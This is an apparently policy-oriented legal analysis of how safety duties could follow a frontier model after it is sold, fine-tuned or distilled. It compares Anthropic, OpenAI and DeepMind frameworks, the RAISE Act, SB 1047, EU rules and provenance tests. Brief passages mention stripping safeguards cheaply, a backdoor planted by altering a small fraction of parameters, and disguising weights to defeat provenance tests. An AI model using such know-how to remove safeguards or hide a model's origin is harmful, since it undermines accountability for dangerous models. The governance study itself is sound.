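Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, focuses on the company and the models it currently operates. Anthropic promises regular Risk Reports on the risks of "Anthropic's models and actions" as of a chosen date. Each report covers every model that Anthropic has publicly deployed, plus internal models that it judges to pose significantly greater risks than those already covered. If Anthropic sold a model and stopped running it, the model would drop out of the next report. The policy does not address sales of weights, successor companies or affiliates. The closest provision requires the Responsible Scaling Officer, the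 employee in charge of the policy, to review "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with it. The officer could use that review to insist on conditions in a sale, though the policy does not specify which ones.

Older versions of Anthropic's policy had more requirements tied to where a model was stored or run. Version 2.2, of May 2025, set conditions under which Anthropic could "deploy or store a model", so it applied even to weights that nobody was using. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, notes that Anthropic's stricter standards also required the company to document compliance when its models ran in third-party environments. Version 3.4 no longer includes that requirement, although Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on the protections it built under those standards.

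Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) ties safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI tracks certain dangerous abilities and promises safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the level it calls High, and also during development at the higher level, Critical. OpenAI was still using this framework on August 7, 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level for its coming model Astra. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) similarly lists "Critical Capability Levels" at which the company considers stronger security for the weights and stronger safeguards on deployment.

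Models trigger the obligations in these two frameworks, but the obligations fall on the company that wrote each framework. Selling the weights might count as a deployment, which would require the seller to have safeguards in place first. But after the sale, the buyer could remove those safeguards without breaking any promise of its own.

Voluntary frameworks are also easy to change. Anthropic can amend its policy with its board's approval, after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Developers make more binding commitments in the separate frameworks they publish to comply with the law, since a large developer can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking its own. Anthropic published one for SB 53 in December 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 28, 2026) serves the same purpose for both SB 53 and the European code of practice.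 In its post about the SB 53 framework, Anthropic argued that federal requirements should apply only to established frontier developers, to spare start-ups and other small firms. Such a law would exempt most potential buyers of a model.

### New York's lost transfer clause

A legislature can close the gap by stating that whoever acquires a model acquires the duties. New York did this in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. The act put its duties on a "large developer", a person that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computation to train such models. Under the definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), if a person transferred "full intellectual property rights" in the model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient "shall be considered the large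 developer" from then on.

Two legal commentaries connect this clause with universities, which the act exempted for academic research in the preceding sentence. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* describes the clause under the heading of that exemption. An article in the National Law Review gives it a narrower meaning, that universities keep their exemption only if they do not transfer the rights to commercial entities. The text supports a broader reading, because the clause applies when "a person" makes the transfer, and the act defines a person to include companies, partnerships and individuals.

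On the broader reading, the 40-person firm would have become responsible for M no matter how little it spent on AI. It would have needed a written safety protocol and appropriate safeguards before deploying M. The act counted even the firm's own use of M as deployment. The firm would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. If it resold all its rights, the next buyer would have taken its place, because the clause was not limited to the first sale.

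But the clause covered only complete transfers. An exclusive license would not have triggered it, because the owner keeps some rights, and neither would placing M with a cloud host. A seller could have kept the duties from passing to a buyer by retaining one minor right, such as permission to use M in research. The seller would then have remained the large developer while the buyer controlled the weights. The clause also didn't require the seller to hand over its test results or safety records, which the buyer would have needed to write a credible protocol.

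New York dropped the transfer clause when it amended the act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the act on December 19, 2025, and signed an amendment she had negotiated with legislators on March 27, 2026. The original was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, on March 19, so the transfer clause may have been in force for about eight days. The amendment repealed the whole article, replaced it with one modeled on California's law and postponed the start until January 1, 2027.

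The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no transfer clause. It defines a frontier developer as one that trains a frontier model, as SB 53 does according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so buying M places no duties on the 40-person firm in New York either. If a competing laboratory that already qualifies as a large frontier developer bought M, however, its framework would have to cover M, because the framework must apply to its frontier models.

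In New York, only a paperwork duty remains. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred." The statement must identify the developer, its main owners and its contacts, but need not name the buyer. The office can require other information and write further rules, so it could ask who now has M. The renewal rule might also cover some exclusive licenses, since federal copyright law treats an exclusive license as a transfer of ownership. However, the New York law does not define ownership of a model.

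Only New York's attorney general could have enforced the duties under the 2025 transfer clause. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The 2026 version lowers these maximums to $1 million and $3 million and again gives private citizens no right to sue under the act. The new office can also impose penalties of $1,000 a day for missing or false disclosure statements.

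### Contracts that require the buyer to take over

If the statute has no transfer clause, Company A can write one into the sale agreement. The buyer would promise to test M, secure the weights, report incidents and obtain the same promises from anyone it later sells M to. A would have to give the buyer its test results and safety records to make those promises workable.

General Motors' bankruptcy offers a precedent for passing on safety duties through a sale agreement. The new company promised in the agreement to comply with federal reporting and recall requirements for vehicles the old company had made. In 2014 the new company paid a $35 million civil penalty for reporting the ignition-switch defect too late, even though its predecessor had built the cars. The agreement worked well because a federal regulator was already enforcing those requirements against car makers.

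M's buyer would face no such regulator. The buyer, a 40-person firm, can promise to behave as if SB 53 applied to it, but a private contract can't make it a frontier developer, so California could not fine it under the act for breaking that promise. Normally only A could sue, and A has been paid and may no longer care, or may have dissolved. Even if A sued, it would struggle to prove a financial loss, because the people at risk from an unguarded model are mostly not parties to the contract. A court might order the buyer to keep its promises, but judges are reluctant to supervise complicated work over many years.

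A careful drafter could name a state attorney general or a safety organization as a beneficiary of the agreement, since American contract law lets an outsider enforce a promise if the parties intended to give that outsider a right to performance. The agreement could also let A take M back after a serious breach, though that remedy has little value if the buyer has kept a secret copy. These terms may still fail if the buyer goes bankrupt, because a bankrupt buyer can often stop performing the contract and leave A with a claim for damages, or sell M free and clear to someone who promised nothing.

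The early draft of New York's RAISE Act would also have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto customers in exchange for access to its products, but the legislature removed that provision too. Under both the 2025 act and its replacement, a large developer may argue in its defense that someone else was responsible for the harm. Company A could therefore use a buyer's promises to protect itself even if it never enforced them.

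### Promises about customer data

Regulators have more experience with companies' promises to protect customers' personal information, which can also outlast the company. Toysmart, an online toy shop, had told customers that it would never share their information with third parties. When the business failed in 2000, it offered its customer list for sale, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, sued. A proposed settlement would have let Toysmart sell the list only with the whole website, and only to a buyer in a related business that agreed to follow the existing privacy policy. Many state attorneys general thought even this too permissive, and the bankruptcy judge declined to approve conditions before a buyer had appeared. A subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Although no buyer of the list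 ever had to follow Toysmart's policy, the case became the usual model for binding buyers to a seller's privacy policy.

Congress changed the Bankruptcy Code in 2005 to limit how bankrupt companies can sell personal information. If a company's privacy policy forbids the transfer of this information, a sale must either be consistent with the policy or go through a review. The court appoints a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise it and considers whether the sale would break other laws.

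The bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic testing company with about 15 million customers, was a larger test of these rules. When the company filed in March 2025, its privacy statement mentioned bankruptcy and provided that the same terms would continue to apply to data transferred to a new owner. The chairman of the FTC wrote to the official overseeing the case that any buyer should expressly agree to be bound by those terms. More than two dozen states went to court to oppose a sale without customers' consent. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, bought the business for $305 million and agreed to honor the existing privacy policies, including customers' right to delete their data. The court approved the sale in June 2025 over the objections of several states, including California.

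In the 23andMe case, the FTC and state attorneys general can act if the buyer breaks its promise, the bankruptcy court can enforce its own sale order, and customers can demand deletion of their data. These parties had leverage because 23andMe had made specific promises to identifiable people, who handed over their data on those terms. A safety framework is addressed to the public at large, and few people could show that they bought or gave up anything because of it. The 2005 bankruptcy provision covers only personal information, so a court approving the sale of M would have no duty to appoint a safety ombudsman.

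Developers could still copy 23andMe's approach. Company A could state in its statutory framework that it will transfer M only to a buyer that adopts the framework and imposes the same condition on later buyers. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to comply with its own framework, so the attorney general could sue A for selling M without that condition. The suit would be against A alone, and the penalty for a first violation could not exceed $1 million. A seller might treat that as a minor cost if the model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

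## Which copies and modified versions the law counts

A sale agreement can require the buyer of Model M to test it and secure its weights, but the buyer may fine-tune M within weeks. The agreement therefore has to define which modified versions still count as M, as does any law that attaches obligations to a model. A definition that is too narrow lets the buyer escape the obligations by making a trivial change, while one that is too broad gives someone who spends a few dollars adapting M the same obligations as the company that spent hundreds of millions training it.

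Legislators also have to decide whether the company that trained the original, the person who changed it, or both are responsible for each version. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, contained a detailed answer. The European Union has since adopted a very different one.

### The family tree in SB 1047

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) starts with a "covered model", which someone has trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. It then adds four kinds of "covered model derivative":

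- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone has changed after training by a method other than fine-tuning
- a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 FLOP
- a copy that someone has combined with other software

The bill defines fine-tuning as adjusting the weights by exposing the model to additional data. Merging M with another model, or editing its weights directly to stop it refusing requests, changes the weights without new data, so the result would count as a copy changed by a method other than fine-tuning. The bill also includes copies combined with other software, so M is still covered when a company builds it into a chatbot. A distilled model is not a derivative, because the list includes only copies and a distilled model contains none of the original's weights.

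Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tunes a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, creates a new covered model and becomes its developer. That person must then meet all the bill's requirements for developers, including a written safety protocol, a yearly independent audit and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. A person who makes a smaller change has none of these duties. A company that buys M and leaves it unchanged has none either, because the bill, like SB 53, defines a developer as whoever trains the model. SB 1047 would therefore have continued to cover M's copies and minor variants however many times they were sold, but Company A would have remained responsible for them.

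The threshold applies to each fine-tuner separately. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that an open-weight model may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before someone downloads it. Two strangers could each add 2×10^25 FLOP, one after the other, and neither would become a developer. If they had planned this together, the bill would have treated them as one person, because its definition of "person" includes a group acting in concert.

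Company A had to guard against theft, report incidents and be able to shut the model down, but only for versions it controlled. Other duties applied to derivatives whether or not A controlled them. A had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It had to take reasonable care to prevent that harm, and it could not release M if the risk from M or its derivatives was still unreasonable.

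The wording on fine-tuned copies has an odd gap. Read literally, it covers a copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, $10 million buys 10^25 FLOP, so the definition would include fine-tuning between 10^25 and 3×10^25 FLOP and exclude anything cheaper. A version of M fine-tuned for $50,000 would be neither a new covered model nor a derivative.

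This was probably a drafting mistake. The blogger Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, reads the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for all fine-tuning below $10 million. A court could have reached the same result by reasoning that a version fine-tuned for less than that was still trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in total, and so is a covered model in its own right. Company A also had to describe how its tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which the bill defines to include fine-tuning of any size and the removal of safeguards.

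Zvi describes larger fine-tunes as the responsibility of the fine-tuner, not the original developer. The bill's text is less clear. Company A's protocol would have had to address the possibility of others using M to create another covered model in a dangerous way, and a harm could count against A if its release of M had "materially enabled" it. If a customer spent $20 million turning M into an adviser on biological weapons, California's attorney general could still have argued that A should never have released M. A could not have avoided this by contract, because the bill would have voided terms that made customers take on A's liability in return for access to M.

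### The dispute over other people's changes

Critics had good reason to complain about how early versions of SB 1047 treated modified models. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a commentary on one draft, found no reasonable definition of what separates a derivative from a new model. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the May 16 version let a developer alter another's model indefinitely without any liability shifting to the developer who changed it. Wu, in *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, reported that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had promised to protect open-source developers once others had substantially fine-tuned their models. The compute threshold for fine-tuning addressed this, and legislators added the $10 million minimum in August.

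Company A would still be responsible for the smaller changes. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued in *Fortune* that developers cannot predict every possible use of their models and that the threat of liability would make them act defensively. Representative Zoe Lofgren argued, in a letter on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats, that small companies have access to advanced models because bigger companies make them available, and that the bill would discourage this by holding the original developer liable for someone else's misuse. Mozilla (2024), in a letter with the AI organizations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, accepted that safety is a shared responsibility but wanted legislators to allocate it in a tailored and proportionate way.

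The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) worried instead about people who modify models. In its letter of August 2, the firm pointed out that the definition of a derivative had no minimum compute or cost, and concluded that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. Brookings replied that the firm had misread the definition of a developer, and the bill's text supports Brookings. The bill placed its duties on developers, so calling a modified copy a derivative placed no duty on the person who modified it.

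Amendments to SB 1047 weakened some objections to it. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* objected that developers would need the ability to shut down every derivative, which is impossible after outsiders have downloaded the weights. The final version required this ability only for models and derivatives that the developer controls.

Supporters of SB 1047 thought the original developer should keep some responsibility. Yoshua Bengio (2024), a leading AI researcher, called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but did not think it was good in all circumstances. He cited an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, in breach of the developer's terms of use. Calvin answered the complaint about fairness by explaining that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially enabled the harm. The developer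 would not be responsible if a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model just as easily without using its model. Brookings added that existing law already expects AI developers to take reasonable care, and that the bill mostly clarified what that means.

Much of this disagreement depends on which changes a developer can foresee. Removing safeguards is easy to foresee. Brookings reports that committed people could strip them from the leading open-weight models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company that publishes weights knows this will happen and can test a stripped version before release. It seems fair to hold the company responsible for running that test.

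Li's objection is stronger if the modifier adds something the developer could not have had, such as unpublished laboratory data on a pathogen. Fine-tuning on that data might also be cheap, and SB 1047 would then have treated it like the removal of safeguards. Company A could have argued that it took reasonable care and could not have known about the data. If a court agreed, nobody would have breached a duty under the bill, because the modifier would not have had one.

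### Distilled models in New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act originally covered some distilled models as well. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* summarizes the version that legislators passed in 2025. That version defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model that cost more than $5 million in compute and was produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model. Knowledge distillation meant supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

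Suppose a rival spent $6 million distilling M into a smaller model with similar abilities. The new model would have been a frontier model under the 2025 act. But the act's duties applied only to large developers, so a rival that had spent less than $100 million on training frontier models would have had no duties. The rule counting distilled models as frontier models mattered more for companies that had already passed the $100 million threshold, because they could not avoid the act's duties by releasing only distilled versions of their largest models.

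The definition would also have left some cases open to dispute. A rival could use M's answers to train a model as large as M, or one that was much weaker in general but just as capable in one dangerous field. It could also use M to grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning, which is not supervised learning in the usual sense.

The March 2026 amendment removed both the distillation provision and the $100 million minimum, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A distilled model now counts in New York only if its own training uses more than 10^26 FLOP, and developers often distill models to avoid using that much compute. Removing the cost minimum broadens the law instead, because a model above 10^26 FLOP will still be covered when computing becomes cheap enough to train it for less than $100 million.

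### The European test for modifiers

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, broadly one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Williams and colleagues noted in early 2025 that the act recognizes that people may fine-tune a model into a new one, but said it was unclear when the fine-tuner would become a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supplied a test for this that July, two weeks before the duties took effect.

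A modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (broadly, its potential to cause serious, large-scale harm). The one-third-of-compute test puts the line for M at 10^26 FLOP. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes this test as an "indicative criterion" for such a change.

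The test applies only to modifications made independently of the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that when the original provider trains its model further, or has someone else do so on its behalf, the result always counts as the same model. Company A could therefore fine-tune M with 2×10^26 FLOP without legally creating a new model, but a customer that did the same for its own purposes would create a new model and become its provider.

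The European threshold is a third of the original model's training compute, so it rises as that compute does. A third of 10^26 FLOP is already more than 3×10^25, so for every model that SB 1047 would have covered by its original training, a modifier could use more compute under the European rule than under SB 1047 before taking over responsibility. If Company A later trained a model with 3×10^27 FLOP, a customer could fine-tune it with 9×10^26 FLOP, three times the compute A used to train M, and remain below the European threshold.

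A different threshold applies if the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* puts this threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. M falls in the higher category because the act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. A customer who could not find out or estimate M's training compute would therefore become a provider after using about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, one thirtieth of the usual threshold for M. Company A could relieve customers between the two thresholds of a provider's legal duties by publishing M's training compute.

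Someone who removes M's safeguards with little compute would not normally cross either line. Since the one-third test is only indicative, the European Commission might still be able to treat such a change as significant because it increases systemic risk. The Commission's own FAQ gives that reading little support. In it, the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third line, and that it expects most fine-tuning to bring no provider duties.

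When a modifier becomes a provider, its duties relate mainly to the change. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the new provider's technical documentation, summary of training data and copyright policy need only cover the additional compute and data. But if the model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and comply fully with the rules for such models. Williams and colleagues note that these rules include evaluating the model and securing it adequately. A company that modified M and became a provider would therefore be spared some paperwork but would still have to do the most expensive work. Company A would remain the provider of the original, and Slaughter and May points out that both companies may have to comply.

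### Model M under both laws

The customer in the earlier example fine-tuned M with 5×10^25 FLOP, which is above SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP but only half the relative European threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The customer would therefore have become the developer of a new model in California, while Company A is still the only provider in Europe.

The California result also depends on cost. Training M took 3×10^26 FLOP and must have cost more than $100 million for M to be a covered model. At the same price per operation, the customer's fine-tuning would cost a sixth as much, or at least $16.7 million, which is above the $10 million minimum. Computing prices would have to fall by at least 40% between the two training runs for the fine-tuning to cost less than that minimum.

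| What happens to M | Responsible under SB 1047 | Responsible under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer uses an exact copy | Company A | Company A |
| Someone strips the safeguards for $2.50 | Probably Company A, despite the gap in the wording | Company A, unless the Commission considers the change significant |
| A customer fine-tunes M with 5×10^25 FLOP | The customer | Company A, if the customer knows or can estimate M's training compute |
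| A customer fine-tunes M with 1.5×10^26 FLOP | The customer | The customer for the new version, and Company A for the original |
| A rival distills M into a much smaller model | Nobody | The rival, if its model is large and general enough to be covered by itself |

Each result has a practical drawback. SB 1047 would have required the customer to write a full safety protocol without requiring Company A, which knows far more about how M was trained, to share its records. The European rules leave the work with Company A, which may not know what data the customer used. The AI Act does at least require A to give documentation to companies that build M into their own systems. It also requires A to assess M's systemic risks, and the act's recitals list the possible removal of a model's guardrails among the influences on those risks.

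### Companies that build products with M

A company can change how M behaves without changing its weights, by giving it new instructions or connecting it to other software. European law usually treats that company as the provider of an AI system and leaves the duties for the model with Company A. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because it found that the parts they had added around the model had elicited the obscene material.

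According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European rules keep a model's original developer responsible for it when others build it into products for the EU, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution there. If Company A has excluded the EU and another firm sells a product containing M there anyway, that firm can become the provider of M itself.

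The 40-person firm that bought M could acquire duties for the model in this way, even if it had never trained or fine-tuned anything. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have had that effect. The exception comes close to a duty that passes to the next holder, but the firm becomes a provider only if it puts M on the European market, not merely by possessing the weights.

Such a firm might struggle to comply, because a provider must document how it trained and tested its model, and only Company A has most of that information. Company A has little reason to help a firm that is ignoring its ban on European sales. The rule may therefore mainly deter firms from selling products in Europe when the original developer will not take responsibility for the model inside them.

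### Models similar to one already assessed

Once the law identifies the provider of a modified model, it must also specify how much of the original assessment that provider has to repeat. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, reduces this work for "similarly safe or safer models". This term, from the final text of July 2025, is broader than "safely derived models", which people sometimes use instead.

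A provider compares the new model with a reference model that has already had a full risk assessment with acceptable results. A model that was on the market before the code appeared can also qualify as a reference. The new model must not raise materially different risks, must score no higher on relevant quick tests of ability, and must have no known differences in design or safeguards likely to increase the risk. If it meets these conditions, the provider can skip some steps, including assessment by independent evaluators.

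The provider must also know enough about the reference model to compare the two models. The code treats companies as having this knowledge of their own models, so Company A could easily use the shortcut for a compressed version of M. A customer who had fine-tuned M with 1.5×10^26 FLOP would need A's cooperation, and would probably fail the ability test if the fine-tuning had made M more capable. A customer who had removed M's safeguards could not use the shortcut in any case.

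Under these conditions, a model unrelated to M could qualify if the provider knew enough about both, while a direct descendant of M could fail after a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning. This is a sensible way to decide how much testing a model needs, but it would be a poor way to decide whether someone owes a duty at all, because nobody could know the answer until they had done some of the testing.

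### Substantial modification in product liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products, including software such as AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. The directive sets no compute threshold for modifiers.

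Product safety rules may specify which modifications are substantial. If they do not, the directive sets two conditions. The modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the level of risk.

Suppose a firm buys M, removes its safeguards for $2.50 and sells a medical chatbot based on it in Europe. The firm has changed M's purpose and increased the risk, so a court could treat it as the manufacturer of the modified product, even though the change took little compute. The firm might argue that Company A had foreseen the change, since any serious risk assessment of M would consider what happens when someone removes the safeguards. If a court accepted that argument, a thorough assessment by Company A would make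 it harder to hold the firm liable under this rule. The firm would probably still be liable as the manufacturer of its own chatbot.

Under the directive, a modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product the modification did not affect. If Company A and the modifier are both liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim full compensation from either.

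The directive has serious limits as a way of making safety duties follow a model. It entitles individuals to compensation for injury and for certain losses of property and data, but it does not require anyone to test M, secure the weights or report incidents. It excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so it would not cover a hobbyist who uploads a stripped version of M for free. It clearly covers AI systems, but courts may have to decide how it applies to a sale of weights alone.

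### Whether modifiers should have duties of their own

Compute thresholds measure how much computing a modification took, which can be a poor guide to how much danger it added. A $2.50 fine-tune is far below SB 1047's $10 million minimum, yet it may remove the main thing that stops M from helping a criminal. A customer who spends $20 million teaching M to translate legal documents may add no danger.

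Williams and colleagues consider several responses to this problem, including placing duties directly on modifiers. Their strongest reason for such duties is that a modifier can undo the original developer's safeguards, so regulating only the developer can fail. The developer can't predict or prevent every dangerous modification. If the law binds only the developer, a regulator may be unable to act directly against the person whose change caused the problem.

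However, modifiers are so numerous and varied that uniform rules would suit few of them, and many know too little about the original model to identify risks. Williams and colleagues worry that direct duties on modifiers would greatly expand regulation and discourage useful adaptations, which the original developers seldom have the capacity or specialist knowledge to make for every field.

An alternative is to make the original developer reduce the risks of modification, for example by adding safeguards or limiting the changes that customers can make. This suits a closed-weight model. If customers fine-tune M through Company A's API, A can reject dangerous training data, test each new version and withdraw it if necessary. One company can do this for thousands of customers. The main drawback is that A may protect itself by becoming too restrictive, which is close to what Li feared from SB 1047.

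Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for everyone and putting some requirements about modification in any regulation of the original developers. They say governments should then monitor modifiers and be ready to introduce targeted duties for those who can still increase risk unacceptably. Clarifying how ordinary liability law applies to modifiers would keep regulation narrow, but they think it may not be enough.

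Their order of priorities is sensible while developers keep control of their most capable models. It works less well after Company A has sold M, because the buyer can then change M in any way without A's knowledge. A regulator that waits for evidence of harmful modifications may find that the buyer has already passed modified copies to others.

The law could avoid some of these difficulties by using different criteria for different duties. A ban on knowingly removing M's safeguards and distributing the result could apply to everyone, regardless of how much compute they used. Legitimate safety researchers would need an exemption, since they often study models without safeguards. The duty to run extensive tests could apply only to people who make large changes or supply their version to many users. The ban would still be hard to enforce against someone who renamed the modified model and uploaded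 it anonymously, unless investigators could show that it came from M.

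## Identifying a model and proving its descent

To enforce a duty that follows Model M, an investigator has to show that a file or online service contains M or one of its descendants. How strong the proof can be depends on whether the investigator has an exact copy, has the weights of a changed version, or can only send questions to a service that someone else runs.

### Exact copies

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash under a modern method. If Company A publishes the hash of M's weights, an investigator who finds a suspicious file can calculate its hash and compare the two. A match is close to conclusive evidence that the file is an exact copy of the weights.

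A hash mismatch proves very little about whether a model descends from M, because changing one of M's billions of weights gives a completely different hash, and so does saving the same weights in another file format. Hashes can therefore support a ban on hosting exact copies of M, but they cannot identify its derivatives.

A digital signature also identifies the publisher. Company A signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can use A's public key to check that A signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend such checks to businesses that download open-weight models, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They argue that testing a model's behavior, however thoroughly, cannot establish which model it is. In one experiment the article describes, researchers planted a lasting backdoor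 by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A user might never notice the backdoor from the model's answers, but the signature would no longer match the file.

Signatures mostly protect people who want the genuine M. Someone hiding M's origin will leave out A's signature and can sign the file with their own key, because a signature shows who vouched for a file but not who trained the model.

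### Comparing weights

Before training starts, a developer fills a model with random numbers. Training adjusts them but leaves traces of the starting point, and a fine-tuned copy inherits those traces. Models that two companies start separately will not share these traces, even if the companies train the same design on the same data.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on this fact. The null hypothesis, the assumption the test can reject, is that the two sets of weights are independent, meaning that each model started from its own random numbers. The test pairs the hidden units of one model, the small components that make up a layer, with those of the other so that the paired units are as similar as possible. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, each unit usually pairs with the one in the same position, whereas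 the units of independent models pair in random order.

The statistic is the Spearman rank correlation between the two orders. For a layer with *h* units, where *d* is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's position, it is:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

The correlation is 1 if every unit pairs with the unit in the same position, and close to 0 if the order is random. The program uses the correlation to calculate a p-value for each layer, which is the probability of a correlation at least this high if the models were independent. It then combines the p-values from all the layers.

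Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B and whose ancestry is publicly documented. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 independent. The test detected all 69 related pairs with extremely small p-values, in many cases below 10^-307, about the smallest number ordinary software can store. The investigator sets the rate of false accusations by choosing a p-value threshold. Flagging only p-values below one in a million will wrongly flag about one independent pair in a million. This guarantee depends on assumptions about how only one of the two models was trained, so Company A could vouch for its own training of M and would not have to trust the suspect's account.

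The traces survive a lot of further training. One of the 21 models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens (word fragments), equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. This would probably exceed the European one-third threshold, at which a modifier becomes the provider of a new model. Investigators may therefore be able to prove descent from M even after the result no longer legally counts as Company A's model. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

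To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models of the same design on the same data from different random starting points. They ran four versions of the test at each of four stages of training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many tests and far above the values for related models.

Someone can defeat the exact test by altering the weights to disguise them. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that tolerates many such alterations and can compare models with different designs. It again separated the related pairs from the independent ones, and it still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also identify which layers of a larger Llama model Meta reused in a smaller one. But it has no mathematical guarantee, and the researchers describe the adversary they simulated as "somewhat strong."

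Newer methods try to recover more of the family tree. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) splits each table of weights into two components, one for telling broad families apart and one for telling close relatives apart. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares weights without running the models. Its evaluation covers only 29 pairs, and it lists larger models, merged models and accidental matches in large registries as subjects for further study. Even if a method wrongly matched only one unrelated model in 10,000, a search through two million models would produce about 200 false matches.

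Evidence that two models are related does not show which came first, or whether either descends from the other. Two firms that each fine-tune Llama, for example, produce related models, neither of which derives from the other. Company A can resolve this if its records show that it trained M from scratch, because any model that shares M's starting point must then derive from M or from an earlier stage of its training. If A had built M on someone else's open model, every other descendant of that model would also appear related to M. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) looked for a measurement that changes steadily during fine-tuning and so reveals the direction of descent, but found an almost consistent direction in only one type of layer.

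### Comparing answers

An investigator who suspects that an online service runs M usually cannot see the model's weights. The investigator can compare the service's answers with M's, but their similarity can mislead about descent. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's outputs differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independent models did, even though CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2.

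In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether a suspect model descends from a supposed parent by using control models known to be unrelated to the suspect. They send the same short, random prompts to every model and record the next token each one produces. They then measure how often the suspect gives the same token as the supposed parent and how often it gives the same token as each control. The null hypothesis for each control is that the suspect agrees with the supposed parent no more often than with that control. The test finds descent only if it rejects the null hypothesis for every control, with at most a 5% overall risk that chance alone produced the result.

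Suppose a service agrees with M on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40%. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance. If the service agreed with M on only 42%, the gap would be too small to pass the test.

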